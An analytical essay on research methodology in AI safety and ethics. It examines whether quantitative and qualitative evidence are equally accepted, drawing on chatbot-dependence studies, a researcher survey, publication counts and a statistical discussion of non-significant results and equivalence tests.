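# Quantitative and Qualitative Research in AI Safety: Whether Both Are Acceptable Evidence

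## Quantitative research, qualitative research and what it means to accept them

AI safety and AI ethics are overlapping fields that study the harms artificial intelligence may cause and how to prevent them. Some of their evidence is quantitative, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models), experimental results and survey answers. Other evidence is qualitative and comes from interviews, fieldwork among the people AI systems affect, and close reading of single cases. Researchers disagree about how much weight each kind deserves. Researchers in education, sociology and information systems had much the same argument in the 1980s and 1990s, and AI researchers have borrowed much of its vocabulary.

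*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether chatbots make some of their users emotionally dependent. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice, an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal, free choice). A questionnaire gave each participant a dependence score from 1 to 5. When the analysis held time of use constant, those who spoke with the chatbot ended with lower scores than those who typed, though long daily use eroded the benefits of voice. Regardless of group, people who spent more minutes a day with the chatbot tended to finish with higher scores.

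Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Some used dedicated products such as Replika, and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They described these as friends, partners, confidants or writing partners. The interviews averaged 44 minutes. One interviewee first asked for a cookie recipe and eventually handed part of their "emotional workload" to several chatbots. Another talked to a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months, decided they could manage alone, and deleted it. A third had married and used the companion much less, but still felt a weaker attachment to it, saying, "It's like a little zoo that lives in my computer."

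The experiment is quantitative research, which turns what it studies into numbers and draws conclusions from them, usually with statistics. The interviews are qualitative research, which draws conclusions from words, actions and contexts. In *Introduction*, which opens a 1988 book on the dispute, the sociologist Alan Bryman gives surveys and experiments as the typical quantitative designs, and participant observation and in-depth interviews as the typical qualitative ones. Each study supplies something the other leaves out. A regression line over 981 people does not show why a particular user stopped, and an average can stay flat while one person's reliance grows and another's fades. Twenty interviews reveal both paths but cannot show how many users follow each.

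### Data, methods and paradigms

Researchers who argue about quantitative and qualitative research often confuse data types, methods and research paradigms. A data type is the form in which data are recorded, either as numbers or as words, images and field notes. A method is a procedure for producing and analysing data, such as a randomised trial or an interview study. A research paradigm is a set of assumptions about what there is to know, how people can learn it, and which methods are therefore appropriate.

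A study can collect qualitative data and analyse them quantitatively. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, invited its users to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. Software built on Claude then sorted every interview into categories, so the main results in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) are percentages. For example, 12% of interviewees raised emotional dependence on AI as a harm, and 5% had seen it first-hand. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The interviews are qualitative data, but the percentages are quantitative findings and have to be justified as such. Readers need to know how accurately the software sorted the interviews and how far active Claude users who agree to an interview resemble other people.

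Qualitative data can also come from sources other than interviews. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) uses posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one, a user describes exchanging tens of thousands of messages with a single companion over more than a year, then feeling something like grief when an update made its replies more distant. The user wrote this without an interviewer, so nobody could steer the account with questions or follow up on it.

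The same method can also serve different purposes. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) interviewed 18 users for an hour each, about as many as Eom and Renner did, to explain patterns in a large quantitative analysis. It expressly did not aim to generalise from the interviews. Eom and Renner had no such analysis and used their interviews to build a theory of what people get from AI companionship.

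Paradigms are harder to see, because researchers seldom state them. Guba and Lincoln (1994), in *Competing Paradigms in Qualitative Research*, define a paradigm as the "basic belief system or worldview that guides the investigator". It consists of answers to three questions: what reality is like, how the investigator relates to it, and how the investigator can find things out. An answer to one restricts the answers to the others. For example, someone who believes in a single reality independent of observers will want to stay detached from it, and therefore to control anything that might distort the result.

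That example describes positivism, which in this debate means the view that research should measure a reality independent of the researcher and test general claims about it. *Qualitative Research in Information Systems* (Myers, 1997) relays a list of its signs: formal propositions, quantifiable variables, hypothesis tests, and inference from a sample to a stated population. The chatbot experiment has most of them. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), reports that the researchers registered their questions and hypotheses in advance and measured the outcomes on existing scales.

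Interpretivism is the view that social researchers must interpret actions to understand what they mean to the people involved. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees has coffee with an AI companion in the morning and checks in again around lunch. A log of the messages would be the same whether the habit was a compulsion, a comfort or a private joke. Interpretivists think the purpose of social research is to understand that difference.

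Opponents tend to make both views sound more extreme than they are. A researcher can run trials without believing that a questionnaire measures dependence as directly as a ruler measures length. Guba and Lincoln use a separate name, postpositivism, for the belief that reality exists but people grasp it only imperfectly. An interpretivist can also accept that there are facts. According to Myers, interpretive researchers hold that people reach reality only through language and shared meanings, which leaves open whether reality is "given or socially constructed". Guba and Lincoln go further in their own position, constructivism, which holds that there are many realities, which people construct in their minds, and that an inquiry creates its findings as it proceeds.

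Researchers who hold either view can use interviews. A positivist interviewer would define dependence before the first interview, ask everyone the same questions in the same order, have two people code each transcript separately, and check how often they agree. This approach treats the interviewee's answers as more or less accurate reports of facts about that person. Eom and Renner, by contrast, call their analysis "interpretivist and reflexive". They let their categories change as they read, treated their own engagement with the accounts as part of the analysis, and resolved disagreements by discussing them and going back to the transcripts. The interviewee with the little zoo also said "I am bonded to it". A positivist coder could simply record that attachment was present, while an interpretivist would want to know what kind of bond the interviewee meant.

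Myers makes the same point about case studies, which some scholars conduct on positivist lines and others on interpretive lines, and concludes that the choice of a qualitative method is independent of the philosophy behind it. That conclusion may be a little too strong. Bryman argues in the textbook chapter *Social research strategies* that methods are tied to particular ideas about how to study social life, and so are not neutral tools, but that this connection can be overstated. Habit and training link interviews to interpretivism and trials to positivism, but neither link is logically necessary.

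Howe and Eisenhart (1990) describe how the dispute over quantitative and qualitative research developed in education. People first saw a choice between established quantitative methods and newer qualitative methods that they viewed with suspicion. Later, one group of scholars argued that the real choice was between theories of knowledge, and some still hold that these theories exclude each other. A researcher can find both surveys and interviews useful without taking a side on that question.

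### Three kinds of validity

Critics of a study usually object to its validity, which can mean several things. One is construct validity, or how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. The score in the chatbot experiment comes from a questionnaire called ADS-9, and reflects distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) look for people who keep wanting something while liking it less and less, because they think dependence can emerge this way. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) checked whether participants were still using the chatbot four weeks after the study ended. A person could easily count as dependent by one of these measures but not by another.

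A higher score among heavy users also need not mean that anybody was in trouble, because participants in the experiment averaged 1.45 on the five-point scale after the first week, close to the bottom. A technical researcher quoted in Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), *Studying People to Study AI*, is blunter about benchmarks that rate AI models from 0 to 100: "it is totally arbitrary. There is no construct validity."

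Internal validity is the degree to which a study identifies a real causal effect among its participants. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk, averaging from one minute to nearly 28 minutes a day. Long conversations may have made people dependent, or people who attach easily may have talked for longer. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers concede that holidays or the season might explain the changes across all groups.

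Other designs each close one of these gaps. Guingrich and Graziano had some of their 183 participants chat with Replika for ten minutes a day and the rest play word games, and after 21 days found no significant overall effect on social health. Kirk and colleagues directly randomised a suspected cause, how much a model behaves like someone seeking a relationship. They adjusted the model's internal activity to vary this behaviour and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different strengths of the adjustment. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had lost most of their early lead in how engaging people found them, but users' sadness at the end of conversations had grown. Because the assignment was random, a prior tendency to attach is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

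External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and systems. Participants in Fang and colleagues' experiment spent a little over five minutes a day with the chatbot, and 71.5% of them had never used a companion chatbot. Their results may not hold for somebody who has talked with the same companion every evening for three years. Eom and Renner found people like that, but through Reddit forums about AI companions, where casual users and people who keep quiet about their companions are unlikely to appear.

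Researchers disagree about these standards. Guba and Lincoln list internal and external validity among the positivist criteria for good research, and trustworthiness and authenticity as the constructivist criteria. But the kind of claim matters more here than the author's philosophy. Researchers who claim that companions cause dependence have to rule out other causes, however they collected their evidence, but they don't have to if they only describe what dependence is like for one user.

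### Who accepts what

Bo and colleagues divide researchers into four areas, each used to working with different evidence. Technical researchers train and evaluate models, work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), study what goes on inside models, or write proofs. The sociotechnical area covers psychology, human-computer interaction, social science and empirical work on fairness. Governance covers policy, law and economics, and the normative area covers philosophy, ethical theory and other conceptual work.

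AI safety and AI ethics both span these areas. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers and found that safety research has mainly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems will be able to do, while ethics research has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm. Researchers who start from a documented harm can interview the people affected. If the harm has not happened yet, there are no victims to interview, but researchers can still run tests on models.

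Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and found no significant preference between quantitative and qualitative research with people. They concluded that diverse forms of such research are "broadly considered epistemically acceptable". This conclusion covers only human empirical research, which collects new data directly from people, so it does not extend to benchmarks.

Whether both kinds of research are acceptable depends on what "acceptable" means. It can mean useful to one's own work. Someone who proves theorems about learning algorithms may have no use for interviews but still respect them as research. It can mean able to justify the kind of belief the evidence is offered for, which is what "epistemically acceptable" ought to mean. It can mean rigorous as usually practised, in which case a person may consistently hold that trials are the right way to establish causes and that most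 trials of chatbots are badly run. Or it can mean sufficient for a decision, which depends on the stakes, so a warning label needs less evidence than a ban.

A study can be acceptable in one sense but not in another. Eom and Renner's interviews justify the belief that some people's reliance on a chatbot fades once they no longer need it, provided one trusts people to describe their own habits. The interviews would not be enough for a regulator deciding whether to restrict companion apps on the grounds that they create dependence, and Eom and Renner say the accounts allow no firm conclusion on that point. Trials can also be insufficient for a regulator's decision. Kirk and colleagues give good grounds for believing that relationship-seeking behaviour increases attachment, by about six points out of 100 on their measure of sadness at parting, but a regulator concerned with teenagers who use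 companions for years would still have to guess how far a month's results from adults apply.

Bo and colleagues asked respondents to what extent they would incorporate each kind of research in their own work, and told them this meant how "relevant/useful" it would be. The question is closest to the first of these meanings, usefulness to one's own work, but the conclusion is about whether beliefs are justified.

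## What AI safety and ethics researchers say about the two kinds of research, and what they publish

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They chose it because, unlike the main AI ethics conferences, it attracts a substantial group of technical safety researchers. They wrote to attendees who had done a minimum amount of research, such as publishing at least one paper. They also advertised on social media and approached researchers who had written influential papers, favouring areas with too few respondents. They offered no payment.

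Of the 93 respondents, 32 gave their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, though 77 identified with more than one area. About 91% worked in North America or Europe, and a third had been doing AI research for two years or less. Only seven worked in industry, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is few given companies' influence on the field.

They then interviewed 17 of the respondents: six technical, five sociotechnical, four governance and two normative. Because these people had volunteered for a follow-up and most had done research with people or come close to it, Bo and colleagues suspect they heard too little from the researchers most sceptical of such work. All six team members have done research with people, so they know its difficulties well but also have some stake in its reputation.

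### What respondents do and what they would do

The survey's two main questions cover the same nine items. The first is "How often do you perform the following types of human empirical research", with answers from "never" to "always". The second is "To what extent would you incorporate the following human empirical research methods", with answers from "definitely not" to "definitely". One of the nine items is human research overall, and the other eight form four pairs: quantitative and qualitative research, lab and field studies, experimental and observational studies, and studies of representative samples and of particular communities. The questionnaire gives behavioural and survey data as examples of quantitative research, and interview data as an example of qualitative research.

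Bo and colleagues calculated a balance score to find out whether respondents leaned towards one side of a pair. The score is a respondent's rating of one kind of method minus their rating of its opposite. For example, a respondent who rates quantitative research 4 and qualitative research 2 scores +2. A respondent who gives both the same rating scores zero, whether the ratings are high or low.

They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the scores for each pair. This test drops the zeros, ranks the remaining scores by distance from zero, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative scores separately. If respondents have no overall lean, the two sums should be similar. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if there were no lean. Bo and colleagues adjusted the p-values because testing four pairs makes a false positive more likely.

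The only significant tendency was a preference for doing field studies over lab studies (adjusted p < .001), which Bo and colleagues interpret as a desire for research under conditions closer to ordinary life. They found no significant tendency toward either quantitative or qualitative research, in what respondents do or in what they would prefer to do, but a non-significant result does not by itself show that researchers accept both.

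The four research areas differed much more than the two kinds of method did. Sociotechnical researchers rated nearly every kind of human research higher than technical and governance researchers did. They did more human research overall than technical researchers (Z = 4.19) and governance researchers (Z = 2.67), and were more willing to do it (Z = 2.69 and 2.79, respectively). Z is the difference between two groups' average ranks divided by the standard error of that difference, so values beyond about 2 would be unusual if the groups were alike. Bo and colleagues left normative researchers out of these comparisons because there were only ten.

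Governance researchers reported doing more qualitative research than technical researchers (Z = 3.25, adjusted p = .002). The two groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to do qualitative research. Technical researchers were more willing than governance researchers to run experiments (Z = 2.27, adjusted p = .04). Bo and colleagues ran 72 such tests and printed only a few of the results, so readers cannot check how the areas compare on every item.

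In every area, respondents rated their willingness to do each kind of human research higher than how often they already do it. Bo and colleagues conclude that researchers value human research more than they practise it. They may well be right, but some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the answers, because a researcher who would "definitely" interview people for a suitable project might still not "always" interview people.

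### Research with people and research without them

In another part of the survey, respondents considered four risks: programmers losing their skills to coding assistants, smaller languages dying out because AI works best in dominant ones, biased AI decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, and human extinction caused by AI with goals of its own. For each risk, they rated how useful several methods would be, some involving people and some not. For extinction, the options included studying a model's internal workings and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems about any worrying behaviour they had seen.

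Bo and colleagues subtracted the usefulness of the non-human methods from that of the human methods. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that gives each respondent a separate starting point, because the same person's answers about four risks tend to resemble each other. The estimates add up as follows, with each subtraction applying only when the condition in brackets is true:

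Lean towards human methods = 0.74 − 0.38 (lower risk) − 0.33 (future risk) − 0.32 (technical researcher) − 0.24 (governance researcher)

The starting value of 0.74 is the lean towards human methods for a sociotechnical researcher considering a serious risk that is already here, such as biased decisions. For a technical researcher considering the same risk, the lean is 0.42. Sociotechnical and technical researchers differ significantly (p = .017), but sociotechnical and governance researchers do not (p = .084). For extinction, which is serious but lies in the future, the lean adds up to 0.41 for sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 for technical ones. Technical researchers clearly favour non-human methods only for the loss of smaller languages (−0.29).

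Bo and colleagues write that technical researchers "systematically undervalue human methods" compared with sociotechnical researchers. The model shows that technical researchers give these methods a smaller advantage, but it doesn't show which group is right. It also provides little evidence about quantitative and qualitative research, because the methods involving people included both. For example, tracking programmers' test results over several years is quantitative, and interviewing the teams that deploy AI is qualitative.

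### What stands in the way

Respondents also rated how much various obstacles had limited their own research with people. Lack of time had the highest average, 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). The table gives averages for some of the other obstacles; the last column includes the normative researchers.

| Obstacle | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
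| Uncertainty about how to do human studies | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing datasets | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Difficulty with ethics compliance | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Doubts about robustness or usefulness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The two areas differ significantly only on the first three obstacles. Research with people is expensive in both. One technical interviewee could not run a study costing about $300,000 after losing a grant, while a sociotechnical interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. But sociotechnical researchers feel the lack of money and participants about as much as technical researchers do, and they still do more research with people. Unfamiliarity with the methods is a likelier explanation for the difference between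 the areas.

Technical and sociotechnical researchers gave equally low ratings to doubts about whether human studies are robust or useful. This is weak evidence that technical researchers do not reject such studies as a source of knowledge, because respondents were rating how much the doubts had held back their own research. Somebody who distrusts interviews and never wanted to do any could truthfully give a low rating.

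The interviewees described more resistance to qualitative research than the survey suggests. A sociotechnical researcher blamed the dismissal of small samples on an obsession with scale, and said "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the researcher asks the right questions and works carefully. A technical student thought qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate than quantitative ones". Another technical student complained that reports of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, often describe successful attacks in too little detail for others to reproduce them or generalise from them. Better reporting would fix that problem, so the complaint is not a reason to reject qualitative evidence in general.

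Some interviewees also criticised quantitative research with people. A manager at a non-profit called existing trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled", and a normative researcher questioned how empirical studies measure trust in AI. But Bo and colleagues found that several interviewees preferred human studies that resemble the measurement they already do, such as uplift studies. These are usually randomised trials of how access to AI changes what people can do.

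Some researchers also mentioned prestige. A student in a theoretical research group wanted colleagues to accept her as a theorist, and said that if she did human studies, "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks was working sociotechnical questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. On average, however, survey respondents rated career concerns (0.93) and publication concerns (1.0) fairly low. Such pressure may be severe for some junior researchers without affecting most of the field.

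The survey and the interviews can both be accurate, because survey respondents rated methods for their own work, whereas interviewees often described what supervisors, colleagues and reviewers think. A researcher can respect interviews as a method and still avoid using them because these other people don't respect them. The interviews can't show how common that is, because they covered only seventeen volunteers, and Bo and colleagues did not ask survey respondents what they thought their colleagues believed.

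### What researchers publish

Published papers show which methods researchers use and reviewers accept. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) counted how many papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, collected new data from people. McKee used a language model to check short passages from the full text of 9,556 papers from 2021 to 2023 for descriptions of new data from human participants, and then to classify each paper from those results. This identified 838 papers, or 8.8%.

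That figure is an upper limit on how many papers studied people in the sense that matters here, because McKee's definition of participants includes annotators, who label images or rate a model's answers to help engineers train or test models. The count also covers AI research in general and does not separate surveys from interviews. Only 17.5% of the 838 papers reported that participants had given informed consent, and 25.8% reported an independent ethics review, which suggests that many of the researchers who collected human data had not adopted the customs of fields that routinely collect it.

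More recent counts cover narrower topics. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explainability, the attempt to make AI models' outputs understandable to people. The papers came from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 77% proposed a new method of explanation. They also used a language model to read the papers, and its results matched their own reading in 88% of 25 spot checks. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that researchers may skip testing explanations on people, their intended audience, because user studies are slow and expensive.

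*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* reports a much lower share for the same topic. This 2025 paper starts with a keyword search for terms such as "end-user" and "interview", which removed over 98% of papers on explainable AI. About half of the remaining papers contained a human evaluation, or 0.7% of the whole literature. A keyword search misses studies described in other words, and McKee, who compared the two approaches, found that some papers mention their participants in only one sentence of the methods section. The difference between 0.7% and 11% is probably due partly to these missed studies and partly to the different sets of papers. Both figures are low, but neither is precise enough to show a trend when compared with McKee's.

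In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 9,172 papers from major language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025 for those in which an AI system writes long text, such as summaries or dialogue. Their counts imply that people judged the output in 61% of these papers in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human judges grew from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, but their share fell because research on long text grew faster. Over the same period, more researchers appear to have used language models as judges.

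Most of these human judges choose between two texts or score them on a scale, so researchers who replace them with a language model are mostly replacing one quantitative measure with another. Qualitative research was hardly part of this work, so a fall in human evaluation doesn't show that the field has turned against it.

Two reviews count qualitative and quantitative papers separately. One of them, *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025), compares research on equity in human-computer interaction (HCI) with research on algorithmic fairness. In HCI, 107 papers used qualitative methods and 46 used quantitative ones. In fairness research, 15 papers were qualitative, 36 were quantitative and 34 were theoretical. A paper could count in more than one category. The two communities share a subject, so the subject alone does not determine the method. Researchers'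 training and reviewers' expectations probably matter too.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) covers 164 papers from two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, and two HCI conferences, CHI and CSCW. Of these, 85 were qualitative, 25 quantitative and 20 mixed. Qualitative research on AI clearly passes peer review, and at some conferences it is common. But these are the conferences where one would most expect to find it, so we can't tell from the review how technical safety researchers would judge the same papers.

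Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the full proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conferences, so they gathered the safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and up to three ways of reducing risk.

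Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often use participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it, and that such methods are "almost completely absent" in safety research. This does not show that safety researchers do no interviews. McKee explains that participatory design aims to give people power over a technology, while research with participants aims to learn something that holds beyond the people studied. A safety researcher could interview fifty engineers about a failure without giving any of them a say in the system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would also have missed any interviews that a paper's abstract did not mention.

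They also found that safety abstracts have become more similar to ethics abstracts over time. They measured this by converting each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The two fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the cause could also be researchers' growing use of AI writing tools, which make everybody's prose more alike. Two abstracts can also be similar in topic even when one reports a benchmark and the other fieldwork.

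Conference counts also miss much of what safety researchers write. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of them post their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an online forum, without waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication that the three months a fast conference takes are "like three years in the rest of the world" for people working on the newest models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints but left out blog posts, so these counts don't measure how much qualitative argument about model behaviour appears on forums. Hobbhahn's remark also suggests that field studies might be at a disadvantage in this area even if everyone respected them, because many take longer than three months before anyone can write them up.

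These counts are all limited as evidence about acceptance. A paper may be missing because reviewers rejected it, or because researchers thought the method worthless or could not afford it. The barrier ratings suggest that cost accounts for a good part of the general shortage of research with people, but they do not show what researchers would do if they had the money.

### Who works with whom

Researchers can learn unfamiliar methods by working with people who already use them. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers reported less collaboration across areas than sociotechnical or governance researchers, and they were less sure how to do human studies than sociotechnical researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration through co-authorship records, which do not depend on researchers' memory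 or self-image.

The study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. It classified each paper by its balance of safety and ethics keywords, and each author by the papers they had written. It then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By its measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, safety or ethics.

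Safety and ethics authors were also further apart in the network than chance would predict. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and left the network unchanged. They also found that the two camps are connected largely through a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors.

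Most of the concentration in this last result arises because a few people in any such network have a great many co-authors. When the labels were shuffled, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths. The division between the camps is real, but 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller measured topics and co-authorship, not methods. Two groups that never write together might both rely entirely on statistics, and a safety researcher might read and trust interview studies without writing one. Their co-authorship network helps explain how technical researchers could remain unfamiliar with qualitative methods, but it cannot show that these researchers reject those methods.

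### How numbers give ethics work authority

Between early 2021 and late 2023, Widder interviewed 75 people who work with technology for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which examines why some evidence counts for more than other evidence inside organisations. Most interviewees worked for companies, and the rest included academics, open source contributors and activists. Widder adapted the questions to each person and took an openly interpretivist approach to analysing the answers, acknowledging that another researcher might interpret them differently.

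Many interviewees saw ethics work as a chore that kept them from their real work of building systems. A common task was filling in a model card, a document that describes an AI model, its uses and its limitations. One engineer complained that this was "subjective", because if a colleague filled in the same card, "his answer might be different". The engineer's team was therefore automating the process with software that would run the model on the data and calculate figures for the card.

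Widder sees this as an attempt to give ethics the same authority as engineering. Software can make the figures consistent, which matters if a company wants to compare models. But two people may also disagree because they foresee different uses or harms, and the company might want to know that. A calculated score would remove the disagreement from the card without resolving it, which is a problem of construct validity, as with benchmarks.

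Another interviewee belonged to a community that makes deepfakes, realistic fake videos of people. He wanted an "objective" debate about their benefits and disadvantages. He believed that about 90% of deepfakes were pornography, but he played down the issue, partly because nobody knew how many users were making it. However, it is possible to know that a particular victim has suffered without knowing how many people make such videos.

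Widder's most detailed case is about a woman of colour who developed virtual reality software that showed users a pair of white hands in place of their own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for a version that people with one hand could use. She first cited research suggesting that diversity would bring users back to the product, and later described how it felt to see white hands where her own should be. Her team told her that "nobody asked for it" and made the hands grey.

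Widder presents this as a case in which an organisation refused to accept lived experience as a legitimate reason. Numbers might not have done better, because the published research also failed to persuade the team. The team's reply suggests that it cared most about what paying customers had requested. A team that ignores a complaint from one colleague might still listen to a qualitative study, in which a researcher gathers many accounts, looks for cases that don't fit, and explains how the conclusions follow.

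Widder also wants to keep quantification. His example is Gender Shades, a project by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that measured how facial recognition systems performed on people of different genders and skin types. The project later featured in testimony to the US Congress. Measurement made a complaint about discrimination more forceful than it might otherwise have been. Widder proposes that people who produce such numbers should state clearly what the numbers leave out, so that other kinds of evidence are still considered.

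His interviews show several ways numbers can gain authority that personal accounts lack. They cannot show how often this happens, because he chose interviewees for their variety and found some through others. Most were technologists in companies, whereas Bo and colleagues' sample was mostly academic researchers. A product team under pressure to release software may dismiss evidence that the same people would accept when reviewing a paper.

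## What the survey's finding of no difference does and does not show

Bo and colleagues write that their result suggests the field regards both quantitative and qualitative research as acceptable. They may be right, but the conclusion depends on three inferences, most of them unstated, and each could be wrong. The first is that respondents favour neither kind of research, because their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. The second is that respondents who favour neither kind regard both as acceptable. The third is that the field shares this view, because the respondents are AI safety and ethics researchers.

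One problem with the reasoning is that the balance score measures only preference. A researcher can prefer one of two methods and accept both, or have no preference because both seem poor. Bo and colleagues found that respondents significantly preferred field studies to lab studies, and they rightly did not conclude that respondents find lab studies unacceptable.

### How an average can hide a split

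If five respondents have balance scores of +3, +2, +1, −1 and 0, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the zero and ranks the rest by their distance from zero. The +1 and −1 tie for ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, while +2 gets rank 3 and +3 gets rank 4. The positive ranks add up to 8.5 and the negative ranks to 1.5. Four scores are too few to support a conclusion, but equally uneven sums from a sample of 93 would be strong evidence of a lean towards quantitative research.

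The test checks whether the differences are symmetric about zero, according to the documentation for SciPy, a library of scientific software. The differences can be symmetric even if the field is split into two opposed camps of equal size. If 46 of 92 respondents rated quantitative research 4 and qualitative research 0, and the other 46 did the reverse, every difference would be +4 or −4. All 92 would be equally far from zero, so each would get the average of the ranks from 1 to 92, which is 46.5. The positive ranks and the negative ranks would each add up to 46 × 46.5 = 2,139. The p-value would be 1, the highest possible, even though nobody in the sample accepted both kinds of research.

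The table compares this sample with two others, counting a rating of at least 3 out of 4 as acceptance.

| Invented sample of 92 | Average balance score | Rank sums | Respondents who accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rate quantitative 4 and qualitative 3; half the reverse | 0 | 2,139 and 2,139 | 92 |
| Half rate quantitative 4 and qualitative 0; half the reverse | 0 | 2,139 and 2,139 | 0 |
| Half rate quantitative 1 and qualitative 0; half the reverse | 0 | 2,139 and 2,139 | 0 |

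The test gives the same result for a field that welcomes both kinds of research, a field split evenly between people who favor one and people who favor the other, and a field that mostly rejects both. It also excludes everyone who rates the two kinds equally, because their difference is zero. If 81 of 93 respondents answered "definitely not" to both and the other 12 were evenly split over which kind they favored, the result would be non-significant.

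A complete split like the one in the table is very unlikely among real researchers. A milder split is more plausible, in which technical researchers somewhat prefer numbers, sociotechnical researchers somewhat prefer interviews, and the two preferences cancel out. Governance researchers do more qualitative research than technical researchers, which is consistent with a milder split, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to do it. Bo and colleagues could settle this by publishing the balance scores for each area.

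### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

Even if no split exists, the survey may have missed an overall lean. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that when a p-value is above .05, the only formally correct conclusion is that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. The study may have had too few participants to reveal an effect.

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles interpreted the result this way. This includes softer statements, such as that two groups were "similar", but 54% to 62% of articles explicitly claimed that there was no effect in the whole population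 of interest. Only 4% to 8% discussed the possibility that an effect existed and the study had missed it.

Lakens recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The margin is the smallest difference that would matter. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference that large in the positive direction and one to rule it out in the negative direction. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% on each side.

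In one study he uses as an example, people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. In a replication with 184 people, harshness averaged 5.22 with organic food and 5.25 without it, on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, both one-sided tests were significant (p = .001 and p = .004). The replication therefore ruled out any effect larger than 0.384 points, which is a stronger result than failing to find the effect.

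Readers cannot run this check on the AI survey, because Bo and colleagues report neither a p-value nor a confidence interval for the comparison between quantitative and qualitative research. But an invented case shows what might lie behind a non-significant result. Suppose 93 respondents have an average balance score of 0.2, a slight lean towards quantitative research, with a standard deviation of 1.3. For simplicity, the calculation uses averages instead of ranks:

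Standard error = 1.3 / √93 = 0.135

95% interval = 0.2 ± 1.99 × 0.135 = −0.07 to 0.47

90% interval = 0.2 ± 1.66 × 0.135 = −0.02 to 0.42

The 95% interval includes zero, so the lean is not statistically significant. The 90% interval fits inside a margin of 0.5 but not 0.3. Whether these respondents rate the two kinds about equally therefore depends on how large a difference counts as negligible.

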